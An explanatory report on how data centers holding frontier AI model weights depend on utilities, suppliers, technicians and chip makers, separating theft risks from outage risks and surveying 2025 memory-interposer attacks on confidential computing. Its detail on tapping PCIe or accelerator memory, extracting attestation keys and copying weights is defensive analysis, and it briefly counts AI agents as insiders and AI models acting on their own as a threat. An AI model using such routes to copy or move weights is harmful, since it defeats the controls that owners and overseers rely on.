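# Confidentiality and availability dependencies in data centers that hold AI model weights

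## What does a data center holding model weights depend on?

A data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of computers, with the power, cooling and network equipment that keeps them running. The largest now train and run frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy of the list and suitable computers can run the model. The company that made the model therefore needs the site to prevent theft of the weights and keep the machines working. It relies on outsiders for both, including electric utilities, fiber carriers, chip makers, guards, repair technicians and often a landlord. Some of them could help someone steal the weights, while others could stop or damage the site but mostly have no way to get at the weights. The two groups call for different protections, such as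 encryption against theft and a second power line against outages, so a company that confuses them spends its money in the wrong place.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats these data centers as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. It recommends planning for attacks by capable states and sophisticated insiders.

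### What the weights are, and why anyone would steal them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and afterwards they largely determine the model's output for a given input.

A copy is valuable because the weights contain the result of the data, computing power and researchers' tricks that went into training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), whose vocabulary much later work uses, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the estimate RAND used, running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The figures are old, but a thief still avoids the cost of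 training and pays only to run the model. That requires only the weights, computers and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

Theft also ends the developer's control over how the stolen copy is used. When a model runs on the developer's own service, the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that an adversary who steals the model can retrain it until the safety measures are gone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the adversary could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

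Frontier weights are terabytes in size. A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up four terabytes. Transferring it would take less than an hour over a link of ten gigabits per second, but about a year over a link that hardware limits to one megabit per second. The same four terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so size hinders theft over a network much more than physical theft. Unlike a lab's other secrets, though, weights are too large to memorize. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation can give away a research idea.

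### From arrival to disposal

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of a site into four zones. Users and outside data come in through the access zone. The storage zone holds the data, and the computing zone holds the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that do the model's arithmetic). Administrators run everything from the management zone.

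Weights either come from training inside these zones or arrive as a finished copy from another site. A popular model has many copies. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers from the cloud regions offering Anthropic's model Claude that its weights are in a large number of ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers.

Encryption scrambles a file with a secret number, the key, and without the key the file is noise. At a site that follows good practice, the weights and keys move roughly like this:

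| Step | Where the weights are | Can someone there read them? | Where the keys are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | On a network link or a portable drive | No, if the sender encrypted them | With the sender and the receiving site |
| Storage | On disks in the storage zone | No | In a key management system, apart from the disks |
| Loading | In the server's main memory, then in accelerator memory | Yes on an ordinary server; with confidential computing, only inside protected hardware | Released to the server or to a protected part of a chip |
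| Computation | In accelerator memory and cores, with some data crossing cables between chips | Yes, in the cores at the least | In the running machine |
| Checkpoints | On their way from accelerators back to disk | Until software or hardware encrypts them | In the key management system |
| Backups | On a second storage system, perhaps at another site | No | Somewhere that survives the loss of the first site |
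| Disposal | On retired drives, or as remnants in memory | Only where someone left an unencrypted copy | Destroyed, which makes the encrypted copies useless |

On an ordinary server, encryption no longer protects model weights once they are loaded for use. The main processor fetches the file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators, so whoever controls that processor can read them too. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that isolates data from the machine's own operator during processing, is meant to prevent this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of rules for the most heavily protected sites, calls for the accelerator alone to decrypt the weights and to encrypt them again before the rest of the server can access them, with the keys held in a part of the chip that the server cannot reach. Commercial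 chips do not yet do this. According to the draft, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depends on a protected area of the main processor, and vendors do not design against physical attacks.

Even on a perfect chip, the weights are readable during computation because the cores multiply by the unencrypted values. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for tamper protection around the cores and accelerator memory, and encryption on the links between chips. A frontier model does not fit on one accelerator, so those links carry traffic that an eavesdropper would want.

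Checkpoints are snapshots that let a training run resume after a fault. Hardware in large clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so the software saves checkpoints often, and a late one is nearly as good as the finished model. Backups add more copies. A specification from the European standards body ETSI, described in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, calls for backup and recovery as well as protection of models while they are stored, transmitted and processed. These aims are in tension because each extra copy makes an outage less damaging but gives a thief another target. RAND lists less secure additional copies among the ways attackers bypass a good defense. Its strictest level also rules out any backup way to access the encryption keys, so a company that lost its keys would lose the weights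 too.

Disposal is routine at such failure rates. An encrypted drive can leave the building safely if nobody outside can get the key. Accelerator memory loses its contents without power, but Guo and Tomlinson warn that when a machine goes straight from one customer to the next, poorly cleared memory may expose remnants of the last job to the new customer.

### Three properties and one boundary

Security engineers distinguish three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can read the weights. Integrity means that nobody has altered the weights, code or hardware without permission. Availability means that the site works when its users need it. Sabotage, unlike theft, is deliberate damage to integrity or availability.

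A confidentiality dependency is a party or component that could expose the weights, or their keys, if it were malicious or compromised. An availability dependency is one that could stop or slow the site. One company can be both.

The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. On an ordinary server, it includes the main processor, the operating system, much of the firmware (low-level software inside devices) and everyone with an administrator's password. Engineers try to keep it small because they have to either check each part or trust it without checking. Confidential computing aims to remove the data center's operator from it. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that Thiergart and colleagues cite, also removes the main processor.

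### Six roles behind the word "owner"

"Owning a data center" can mean several things. The landowner owns the ground and may never enter the building. The building owner owns the structure and usually its power and cooling plant. The operator runs the site day to day and decides, in practice, who can enter. The hardware owner owns the servers, and a maintenance contractor repairs them or the plant around them. The tenant is the party whose workload runs there.

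One company may fill all six roles, or six companies may fill one each. An AI company can own the accelerators in somebody else's building, or own the building and hire a firm to run it, and news reports might describe either arrangement as the company's own data center. For confidentiality, ownership matters less than who can physically access the machines or log into them.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared facilities. Users want their data private, the model's owner wants its weights safe, and the operator has to protect the site from malicious code that either of them might bring in.

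### The parties a large site relies on

Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, power and cooling to a separate document, so their zones cover only some of a data center's dependencies. A fuller list follows.

- Electric utilities deliver power through lines and substations.
- Grid operators balance supply and demand across a region and can call on large users to cut consumption.
- Suppliers of generators, batteries and fuel cover the time when the grid fails.
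- Water utilities and cooling suppliers provide the water, chillers, pumps and coolant that carry heat away.
- Fiber carriers provide the long-distance links to other sites and to customers.
- Vendors of operational technology supply the control systems for power, cooling, doors and fire protection.
- Builders put up the walls, lay the cables and keep the drawings.
- Guards and cleaners work inside the perimeter, often for an outside firm.
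- Chip designers, chip factories and server makers supply the machines that hold the readable weights.
- Firmware makers write the code that starts each device, and later send updates for it.
- Administrators of the management network, a separate network for controlling servers even when they are switched off, restart and reconfigure machines from a distance.
- Software suppliers provide operating systems, drivers and libraries such as PyTorch, which attackers targeted through a malicious add-on package in December 2022.
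- Repair technicians replace failed parts.
- Disposal firms take the old ones away.
- The AI company's own staff hold passwords and approve changes, and so, increasingly, do its AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count as insiders.

### How strong an attacker?

Whether an attacker could realistically reach the weights through any of these parties depends on who the attacker is; an amateur, for example, will not bribe staff at a chip factory. RAND interviewed 32 experts, collected 38 ways of stealing weights, and had the experts score how feasible each was for five grades of attacker. In 2024, it used the results to define five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels before it.

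| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access control; encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | Opportunistic work by professionals | Keys in a key management system; guarded sites with logged visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard; sweeps for unauthorized devices |
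| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND wrote that a system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker. For SL5, it wrote only that one could plausibly claim this, and that nobody could reach that level in 2024. Its experts agreed well on SL1 and SL2 but poorly on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. From SL3 upward, RAND calls for scrutiny of the whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

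The *SL5 Standard* attempts to turn the fifth level into requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI labs, government specialists and data center companies, published version 0.1 in March 2026. The goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues start with whatever takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. They assume an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure and access built up over decades. They mainly have in mind a lab close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal work than for sale.

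RAND's study covered only theft, while the draft standard covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. The standard's building requirements can vary depending on whether a company is concerned only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage. Its central measure is the Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network, within a single facility, that contains every system with direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media. As the draft states, this limit works only if the weights are much larger than the useful output. The limit could also make training across several sites impractical.

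In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, which is some way from this. The estimate was a personal one and is now a year and a half old.

### What is publicly known of weight theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. RAND did count one leak, arguably two, that permanently released a leading model of its time: Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak is a documented break-in at a data center.

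Attackers have gained access to things other than weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, though ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that no algorithms or training data are believed to have leaked. In April 2026 a group of outsiders was found to be using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, without permission. They reportedly got in through a supplier, using the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They could use the model, but there are no reports that they obtained its weights.

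The large-scale copying that companies and governments report is distillation, in which someone queries a model many thousands of times and trains another model on the answers. Distillation copies some of the model's abilities without taking its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026), Google had seen an increase in distillation attempts by February, but had observed no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced hacking groups usually linked to states.

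None of this is strong evidence that the weights have been safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew about had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups go unnoticed for years, and copying a file leaves the original in place.

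## How can one tell a theft risk from an outage risk?

An analyst can tell a theft risk from an outage risk by examining one party at a time, such as the electric utility or the firm that repairs the servers. The analyst assumes that the party is wholly hostile and good at its job, and that it uses everything its role gives it, such as door keys, passwords, the right to send updates or control of a valve. The analyst then asks three questions, which correspond to confidentiality, availability and integrity.

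- Can it reach readable weights, or the keys that would make them readable?
- Can it stop the site?
- Can it alter what runs there?

A party that can stop the site is an availability dependency, and if it can also reach the weights or keys, it is a confidentiality dependency too. A party that can alter what runs there can sabotage it, and can often steal the weights as well. Thiergart and colleagues note that an accelerator's firmware implements its other protections, so an attacker who can change the firmware can switch off memory isolation and encryption. Anyone who can alter the code that handles decrypted weights therefore counts as someone who can read them.

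The assumption of hostility also covers honest suppliers, because an attacker who has hacked or bribed a supplier can do whatever the supplier can. The test counts only what a party's role adds to its abilities. It ignores the fact that a utility worker could climb the fence at night, because anyone else could too. The test also covers only whether a party could reach the weights, not whether it could get terabytes of data out of the building. A hardware limit on outgoing traffic might still stop an attacker who has reached the weights.

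The answers below assume ordinary servers without confidential computing, with encryption on the disks and on every link that leaves the site.

| Party | Reach readable weights or keys? | Stop the site? | Alter what runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utility | No: its lines deliver power and have no data connection to the servers | Yes, once the backup fuel runs out | No: it has no access to the servers |
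| Cooling supplier | No: it handles water and pumps | Yes: servers shut down when they overheat | No: coolant cannot rewrite code |
| Fiber carrier | No: it sees only encrypted traffic | Partly: it can cut off users while the machines keep running | No: the receiving end detects altered traffic |
| Vendor of power and cooling controls | No, if its systems are on a separate network | Yes: its software can switch off pumps and breakers | No, on the same condition |
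| Guard with access to the server rooms | Yes: can reach running machines or admit someone who knows what to do with them | Yes: can damage equipment | Yes: can let someone plant a device |
| Repair technician | Yes: handles the machines that decrypt the weights | Yes, though perhaps only a few racks at a time | Yes: can swap a part |
| Maker of server firmware | Yes: its code runs beneath the operating system | Yes: one bad update can disable every server | Yes: it writes some of what runs |
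| Management network administrator | Yes: can take over a server that has loaded the weights | Yes: can switch servers off | Yes: can change firmware and startup settings |
| Accelerator designer | Yes: the chip computes on unencrypted weights | Yes: a hidden fault could halt the chips | Yes: can build in a back door |
| Employee who controls the keys | Yes: can release them | Yes: can withhold or destroy them | No, unless the same person also approves code |
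| Disposal firm | No, unless someone left an unencrypted copy on a drive | No: it takes only retired parts | No: nothing it takes returns to service |

Every party here that can clearly steal the weights can also stop the site, but several others can only stop it. Therefore, only some suppliers need screening for espionage. Guo and Tomlinson similarly discuss model theft as an insider threat and back doors as a hardware supply chain threat, but treat an attack on power or cooling as a denial of service.

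Some of the answers in the table are conditional. The control vendor poses no risk to secrecy only while its systems stay off the servers' network, and a hurried contractor can connect them in an afternoon. Someone therefore has to apply the test to the site as it stands and repeat it after every change. Because the test considers parties one at a time, it can also miss the risk of parties working together. For example, a disposal firm holding encrypted drives can't read them without help from an employee who has the key.

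### Why the two risks behave differently

Theft of model weights cannot be undone. The company can change its keys afterward, but the thief still has a readable copy, which loses value only as better models appear. Most outages end when the power returns or a technician finishes the repair, and the company loses some income, some time and the work done since the last checkpoint.

An outage can destroy data permanently. In late September 2025, a fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service took down 647 government computer systems, and staff had restored only 110 a week later. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, which held about 858 terabytes of work files for 125,000 officials. The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reported that the government considered G-Drive completely lost. It had no backup, which an official explained by saying that it was large-capacity,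 low-performance storage. About 200 copies of a four-terabyte model would take up the same space, and a lab that kept its only copy in one building would run the same risk.

Encryption can protect against theft by a hostile party, but not against an outage. A hostile fiber carrier that sees only encrypted traffic will learn little beyond its timing and volume, but it can still cut the cable and leave it unrepaired. To stay connected, the site needs an alternative, such as a second carrier on a different route.

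Adding suppliers is the usual remedy for unreliable ones, but storing the weights with more suppliers increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy.

### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a company keeps a full, usable copy of its model at each of three sites. All the numbers here are invented. Each site has a 2% chance of a theft each year and is down 1% of the time, and nothing that happens at one site affects the others.

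The chance that none of the three has a theft in a year is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1%, so the chance of at least one theft is 5.9%. The chance that all three are down at a given moment is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is about half a minute a year. For *n* sites, each with a yearly theft risk *p* and a downtime share *q*, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that all are down at once is *q*ⁿ. Going from one site to three makes theft almost three times as likely and a total outage ten thousand times less likely.

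Copying a service onto several servers guards against outages but can make theft easier. *How to Securely Replicate Services* (1994) observes that many servers are often harder to protect from an intruder than one. Engineers prefer the copies to run different software, so that one bug cannot stop them all. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Confidentiality* (Yin, Venkataramani and colleagues) points out that this variety also makes it more likely that at least one copy has a hole that lets an attacker in, which is enough to leak the data.

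The one-in-a-million figure also holds only if the sites fail independently. Suppose all three are on the same regional grid, and a tenth of each site's downtime, or 0.1% of the year, comes from blackouts that hit them all. All three are then down about 0.1% of the time, a thousand times as often as before, and a fourth site on the same grid would barely help.

Shared firmware has the same effect on uptime, since one faulty update can disable servers at every site on the same day. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the systems that manage servers and their firmware can cascade across a cluster. Shared firmware also affects the risk of theft. If its maker brings a further 1% yearly chance of theft, the total rises from 5.9% to 6.8%, and better locks at the sites would not reduce that added risk. Using a different maker at each site would prevent one bad update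 from disabling every site. But if each maker brought its own 1%, the chance of theft would rise to 8.7%, because a thief could choose the weakest maker.

Two suppliers do help secrecy when a thief has to defeat both of their protections. For links between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues call for at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. If each device has a 2% chance of a secret flaw and is down 1% of the time (invented numbers again), the chance that both have flaws is 0.04%, but the link is down about 2% of the time because either device can stop it. Their draft lists as an open question how to arrange backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

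Yin and colleagues designed a layout that could help. It was meant for filters that check what replicated servers send out, and it tolerates one faulty filter by using two separate chains of two filters each. The same layout with encryptors would bring the downtime to about 0.04% and the chance that some chain has two flawed devices to about 0.08%, if the faults are independent. Both figures are lower than the corresponding ones for a single device, but the layout requires four devices on each side of the link.

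All of this assumes that any one of the three sites can serve users alone. A training run that needs all three working in sync stops whenever one goes down. It has about a 3% chance of being stopped at any given moment, which is higher than at a single site, and it also has the 5.9% theft risk.

### Splitting the key

Stored weights can avoid the trade-off between theft risk and outage risk because their secrecy depends on a tiny key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) explains that a single accident can destroy a key kept in one well-guarded place, while extra copies increase the risk of betrayal and break-ins. Shamir's solution divides a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them recover it, but *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

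When two pieces are enough to recover the secret, the scheme can use a straight line. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 at each step. Its heights at steps one, two and three are 10, 13 and 16, and each holder gets one of these heights and its step number. Any two holders can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One holder alone has a single point, and a line through it can start at any height. For a larger threshold *k*, a curve (a polynomial of degree *k* − 1) replaces the line. Real systems also do the arithmetic modulo a prime, wrapping around like the hours on a clock, so that every possible secret remains equally likely to someone with too few pieces.

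Here is the scheme with the earlier numbers, now applied to three places that hold a key or a piece of one:

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key in a year | Chance that the key is unavailable at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| One copy in one place | 2% | 1% |
| Three full copies | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
| Three pieces, all of them necessary | 0.0008% | 3% |
| Three pieces, any two sufficient | 0.12% | 0.03% |

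The last arrangement beats the single copy in both columns. The figures assume that a thief has to collect enough pieces within the same year. Shamir describes a way to enforce this, in which the holders draw a new line through the same secret and replace their pieces, so that an old stolen piece does not combine with a new one. The figures also assume independence, as before, which would not hold if three machines had the same flawed firmware, and three pieces on those machines would not be much better than one.

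Even experts have made the mistake of requiring every piece of a split key. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body of the people who invent such schemes, announced that it could not read the result of its own election. Decryption required all three trustees' parts of the key, and one trustee had lost theirs. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, relayed the association's statement that the design was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding. According to NDTV, the association will require only two of the three keys in future.

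With the key split this way, the company can keep encrypted copies of the weights in as many places as it likes, since a thief can't read a copy without the key. This works only while the weights are in storage. Yin and colleagues explain that secret sharing suits services that store or pass on data without reading it, because a server can't process data it can't read. By the time an accelerator starts computing with the weights, the holders have combined their pieces and the machine has the whole key, so whoever controls that machine can decrypt the weights without the holders.

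A company could instead try to give each server enough data to do part of the job but too little to be worth stealing. Yin and colleagues call this approach practical, but say the designer has to choose the fragment size carefully in each case. A frontier model is already split across many accelerators, but that does little for secrecy when the same administrators control them all. Cryptographic methods can also compute on split data without reassembling it, but they are far slower than ordinary computation. Three sites that each run the model therefore still face the 5.9% risk.

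### Other measures that pull both ways

Some protections against theft can be used for sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an accelerator might erase its sensitive data when it detects tampering. This would stop a thief who opens the chip to get the keys, but an intruder who can't read the data could still trigger the sensors on purpose and shut down the machine. The outage would last until the weights and keys were reloaded from copies elsewhere, but if the erased key was the only copy, the intruder would have destroyed the model.

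Rules about people cause more routine delays. The same draft requires two authorized people to be present in the protected area at all times, and outside vendors need a continuous escort with the highest clearance. If a large site needs 20 one-hour repairs a day and two cleared employees have to watch each one, that takes 40 hours of scarce staff time a day, and broken machines wait whenever the staff are busy. Some commands also need two people's approval, but the NIST text that the draft builds on includes a caveat that organizations should consider the risk where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. A sensible rule would require two people to release a key but let one person shut off a leaking coolant pipe.

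Keeping weights in one facility gives thieves fewer places to attack and no long-distance link to tap, but a fire like the one in South Korea could destroy them. The draft lets a company build more Weight Enclaves elsewhere, provided that no network connects them directly. The company can then have a second site ready to take over, though its copy of the model will be only as recent as the last delivery of encrypted drives.

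The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates the response to an incident. If a theft may be under way, there is a strong case for disconnecting at once, because the company can recover from a day offline but cannot get stolen weights back. But if a company is known to disconnect at once, anyone who can fake a convincing alarm can stop its work.

### Where official work draws the line

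The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published on July 27, 2026 and open for comment until September 25, makes a similar division with a slightly different boundary. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the control systems for power and cooling to a separate effort, which fits the distinction between theft and outage. But it also leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff, all of which matter for theft, so a company that used the draft's scope to define the theft problem would overlook the guards and repair technicians.

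The program of a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), was divided in much the same way. One discussion group covered computing infrastructure, another covered the supply chain, and a third covered facilities, which combined power and construction with physical and personnel security.

The SL5 draft comes closer to the test because its building rules depend on whether a company fears sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues take those rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for rooms where people handle secret material. They group sabotage with the theft of algorithms and with AI models that act on their own. The draft doesn't specify how isolated protected areas must be from one another when they share power, cooling and fire suppression.

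## What could someone with physical access take?

What someone with physical access could take depends on which parts they can touch and whether the server is running. A technician who removes a drive from a well-managed server gets encrypted files without the key. While the server is running, however, it also contains the weights in readable form.

The weights reach the accelerators over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the accelerators. They then stay in the accelerators' own memory, unchanged and unencrypted, for as long as the service runs (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*). The cores read them on every pass through the model, and decrypting them each time would be too slow.

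Someone who copied that memory could work out from the bytes alone where each layer begins and what shape it has, because common software such as PyTorch and vLLM places weights in large unbroken blocks in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, which rebuilt a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic.

| Part | On an ordinary server | With NVIDIA's confidential computing |
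|---|---|---|
| Drives | Encrypted weights | Encrypted weights |
| Main memory | Readable weights during loading | Encrypted weights, but researchers got around this kind of encryption in 2025 |
| PCIe link | Readable weights during loading | Encrypted weights |
| Links between accelerators | Readable data from the computation | Readable on Hopper chips in eight-accelerator mode; encrypted on the newer Blackwell |
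| Accelerator memory | Readable weights the whole time | Readable weights behind access controls |
| Debugging ports | A possible way into memory | Disabled on the accelerator |

Accelerator memory is the most valuable target but the hardest to tap, because its chips sit in the same package as the processor cores. Main memory modules plug into sockets that anyone who opens the server can reach.

### Six groups of people

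Repair technicians have the widest access to hardware because they routinely open servers to replace drives, memory modules, cables and whole accelerators. Little of what they remove would help a thief, but they could leave behind a small device that records data passing between a memory module and its socket or over the PCIe link. A repair usually ends with a restart, which sends the weights through both connections again. An operator worried about its technicians needs someone else to inspect the server before the weights are reloaded.

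A technician who also has a login could copy the files instead of taking the hardware. A fast portable drive can write two gigabytes per second, so copying a four-terabyte model would take 33 minutes.

Hardware vendors send engineers when local staff can't fix a fault. These engineers handle the same parts as the technicians, but they also bring diagnostic equipment, a detailed knowledge of the design and a good reason to take a failed part away. Debugging ports are designed to let them look inside a chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the accelerators disable the usual debugging port in confidential mode. The chips also block the paths by which a server's management computer could reach a customer's data.

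Guards seldom have reason to touch a server, but they control doors, visitor logs and cameras, so a thief would recruit them to give someone else time alone with the servers. Cleaners would be less useful to a thief. Any who work in the server rooms pass close to the racks, but a locked rack door prevents most of what they could do. To get at more than an exposed port, a cleaner would need tools, training and an open server.

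Construction crews normally leave before any weights arrive, but they have plenty of opportunity to prepare a later theft. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy institute report that drew on 21 experts, lists tampering with cables, cooling and power equipment before installation among the neglected attack routes. Crews also return when a site adds a second hall, which may put hundreds of builders next to a first hall that is already running a model.

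Disposal firms receive encrypted drives and dead machines. A retired processor that still works is a less obvious problem than a drive, but it contains secrets installed at the factory that identify it as genuine. Since 2025, researchers have known how to extract some of these secrets cheaply.

### How confidential computing is meant to keep them out

Confidential computing creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area inside a processor that the machine's operating system cannot read. The processor encrypts whatever the protected program writes to main memory and keeps the key on the chip, so someone who taps the memory sees only encrypted data.

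Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a developer's account of how to use this for a model that runs on someone else's machines. Pattern Labs is a security company, now called Irregular. Since the weights have to become readable somewhere, the design tries to make sure that it happens only inside a TEE running approved code:

1. The company encrypts the weights and stores them. A key management system holds the key.
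2. When a server starts the protected program, the hardware measures it, which means computing a short fingerprint of the code and of the software that started it.
3. The hardware signs these fingerprints, together with a fresh public key that the program has just generated. The signed document is called an attestation.
4. The key management system checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprints match the approved ones.
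5. If they do, it encrypts the weight key with the fresh public key and sends it back. Only the program inside the TEE can open the result.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

If a technician changes the program to save a copy of the weights, the program's fingerprint changes and the key never arrives. This protects the weights better than an ordinary server, where an administrator's password would be enough to copy them.

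A cloud provider's key management system is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who took over the company's administrator account could edit one policy, grant themselves access and decrypt everything. A system on the company's own machines avoids this, though it is hard to build well. The system can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's levels SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. For very dangerous models, they suggest keeping the system offline except when a server needs the key.

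Data center operators must still trust the chip maker. An attestation means that hardware with a particular secret key signed a particular document, and that key came from the manufacturer. If the key leaks, or the chip contains a back door, every check still passes and the weights go to an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues write that an attacker who can modify the chip during manufacturing can bypass all the other mechanisms.

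The people who write and build the protected program also stay in the trusted computing base. The program handles readable weights, so a compromised compiler on the build machine could add code that leaks them without appearing in the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that several parties can repeat and compare bit by bit. They also raise the possibility that training inside a TEE from the start could keep the weights from the company that trained them.

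### What NVIDIA's accelerators protect

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper accelerators and kept it in Blackwell. In confidential mode, the accelerator encrypts everything that enters or leaves it over PCIe, which defeats a Hermes-style tap. Blackwell also encrypts the links among up to eight accelerators that serve one protected virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Rubin generation extends this protection to a whole rack.

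Nertney and Mandakolathur list a main processor with its own TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, as a requirement for Hopper and Blackwell. The processor's TEE usually decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and passes them on. During this step, the weights are briefly in main memory, where only the processor maker's encryption protects them from a device in the memory socket. The SL5 draft requires that only the accelerator decrypt the weights, which would remove this weak point.

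Vendors differ on how much physical attack this should withstand. Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is true of Intel and AMD but a little too simple for NVIDIA. NVIDIA's paper includes "basic physical attacks" in its scope and excludes only sophisticated ones. Its stated goal is to prevent interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a component and its socket, from leaking data from PCIe or main memory. However, NVIDIA does not encrypt main memory. Intel and AMD do, but they do not promise to protect it against interposers.

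Jain and colleagues report that most models in service run without confidential computing, which leaves the main memory and PCIe link open to anyone who can attach a device. They put the slowdown from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20%. NVIDIA advertises near-native speed for Rubin, so performance may be becoming a weaker reason not to use it.

For machines without it, Jain and colleagues propose shuffling the weights in accelerator memory so that a raw copy comes out jumbled. They say this is meant to make theft harder, and they concede that it fails against anyone who controls the operating system, because that person can also get the record of the shuffle.

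### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, three research projects showed that cheap hardware can defeat memory encryption on server processors. All used an interposer between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Equipment | Access | Processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | The motherboard, plus privileged software access | Intel with SGX and AMD with SEV-SNP, using DDR4 memory | Data from protected memory |
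| WireTap | Under $1,000 | The server | Third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX, using DDR4 | The key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The server, plus a modified operating system | Intel Xeon from the fourth generation to Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5, using DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP (the current form of SEV) protect whole virtual machines. Recent servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

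The weakness arises because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot decrypt the memory can still notice when a value repeats and sometimes infer what it is. NVIDIA's paper calls this property unacceptable for PCIe traffic, which the company's chips encrypt differently with each message.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers also varied its encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the server design raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A frontier model does not fit in 512 megabytes, so AI companies in particular need the larger memory, even though the server design does not vary its encryption.

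Battering RAM is the cheapest of the three attacks and the only one that actively interferes with memory. Its interposer makes two addresses point to the same physical location, which can give an attacker access to protected memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built it. KU Leuven says that one way to reach the motherboard is through data center maintenance staff, and that the attack leaves no trace.

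WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue, intercepts data without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it can be built from second-hand electronics. The researchers said in a statement carried by The Hacker News (2025) that the key WireTap extracts lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without protection.

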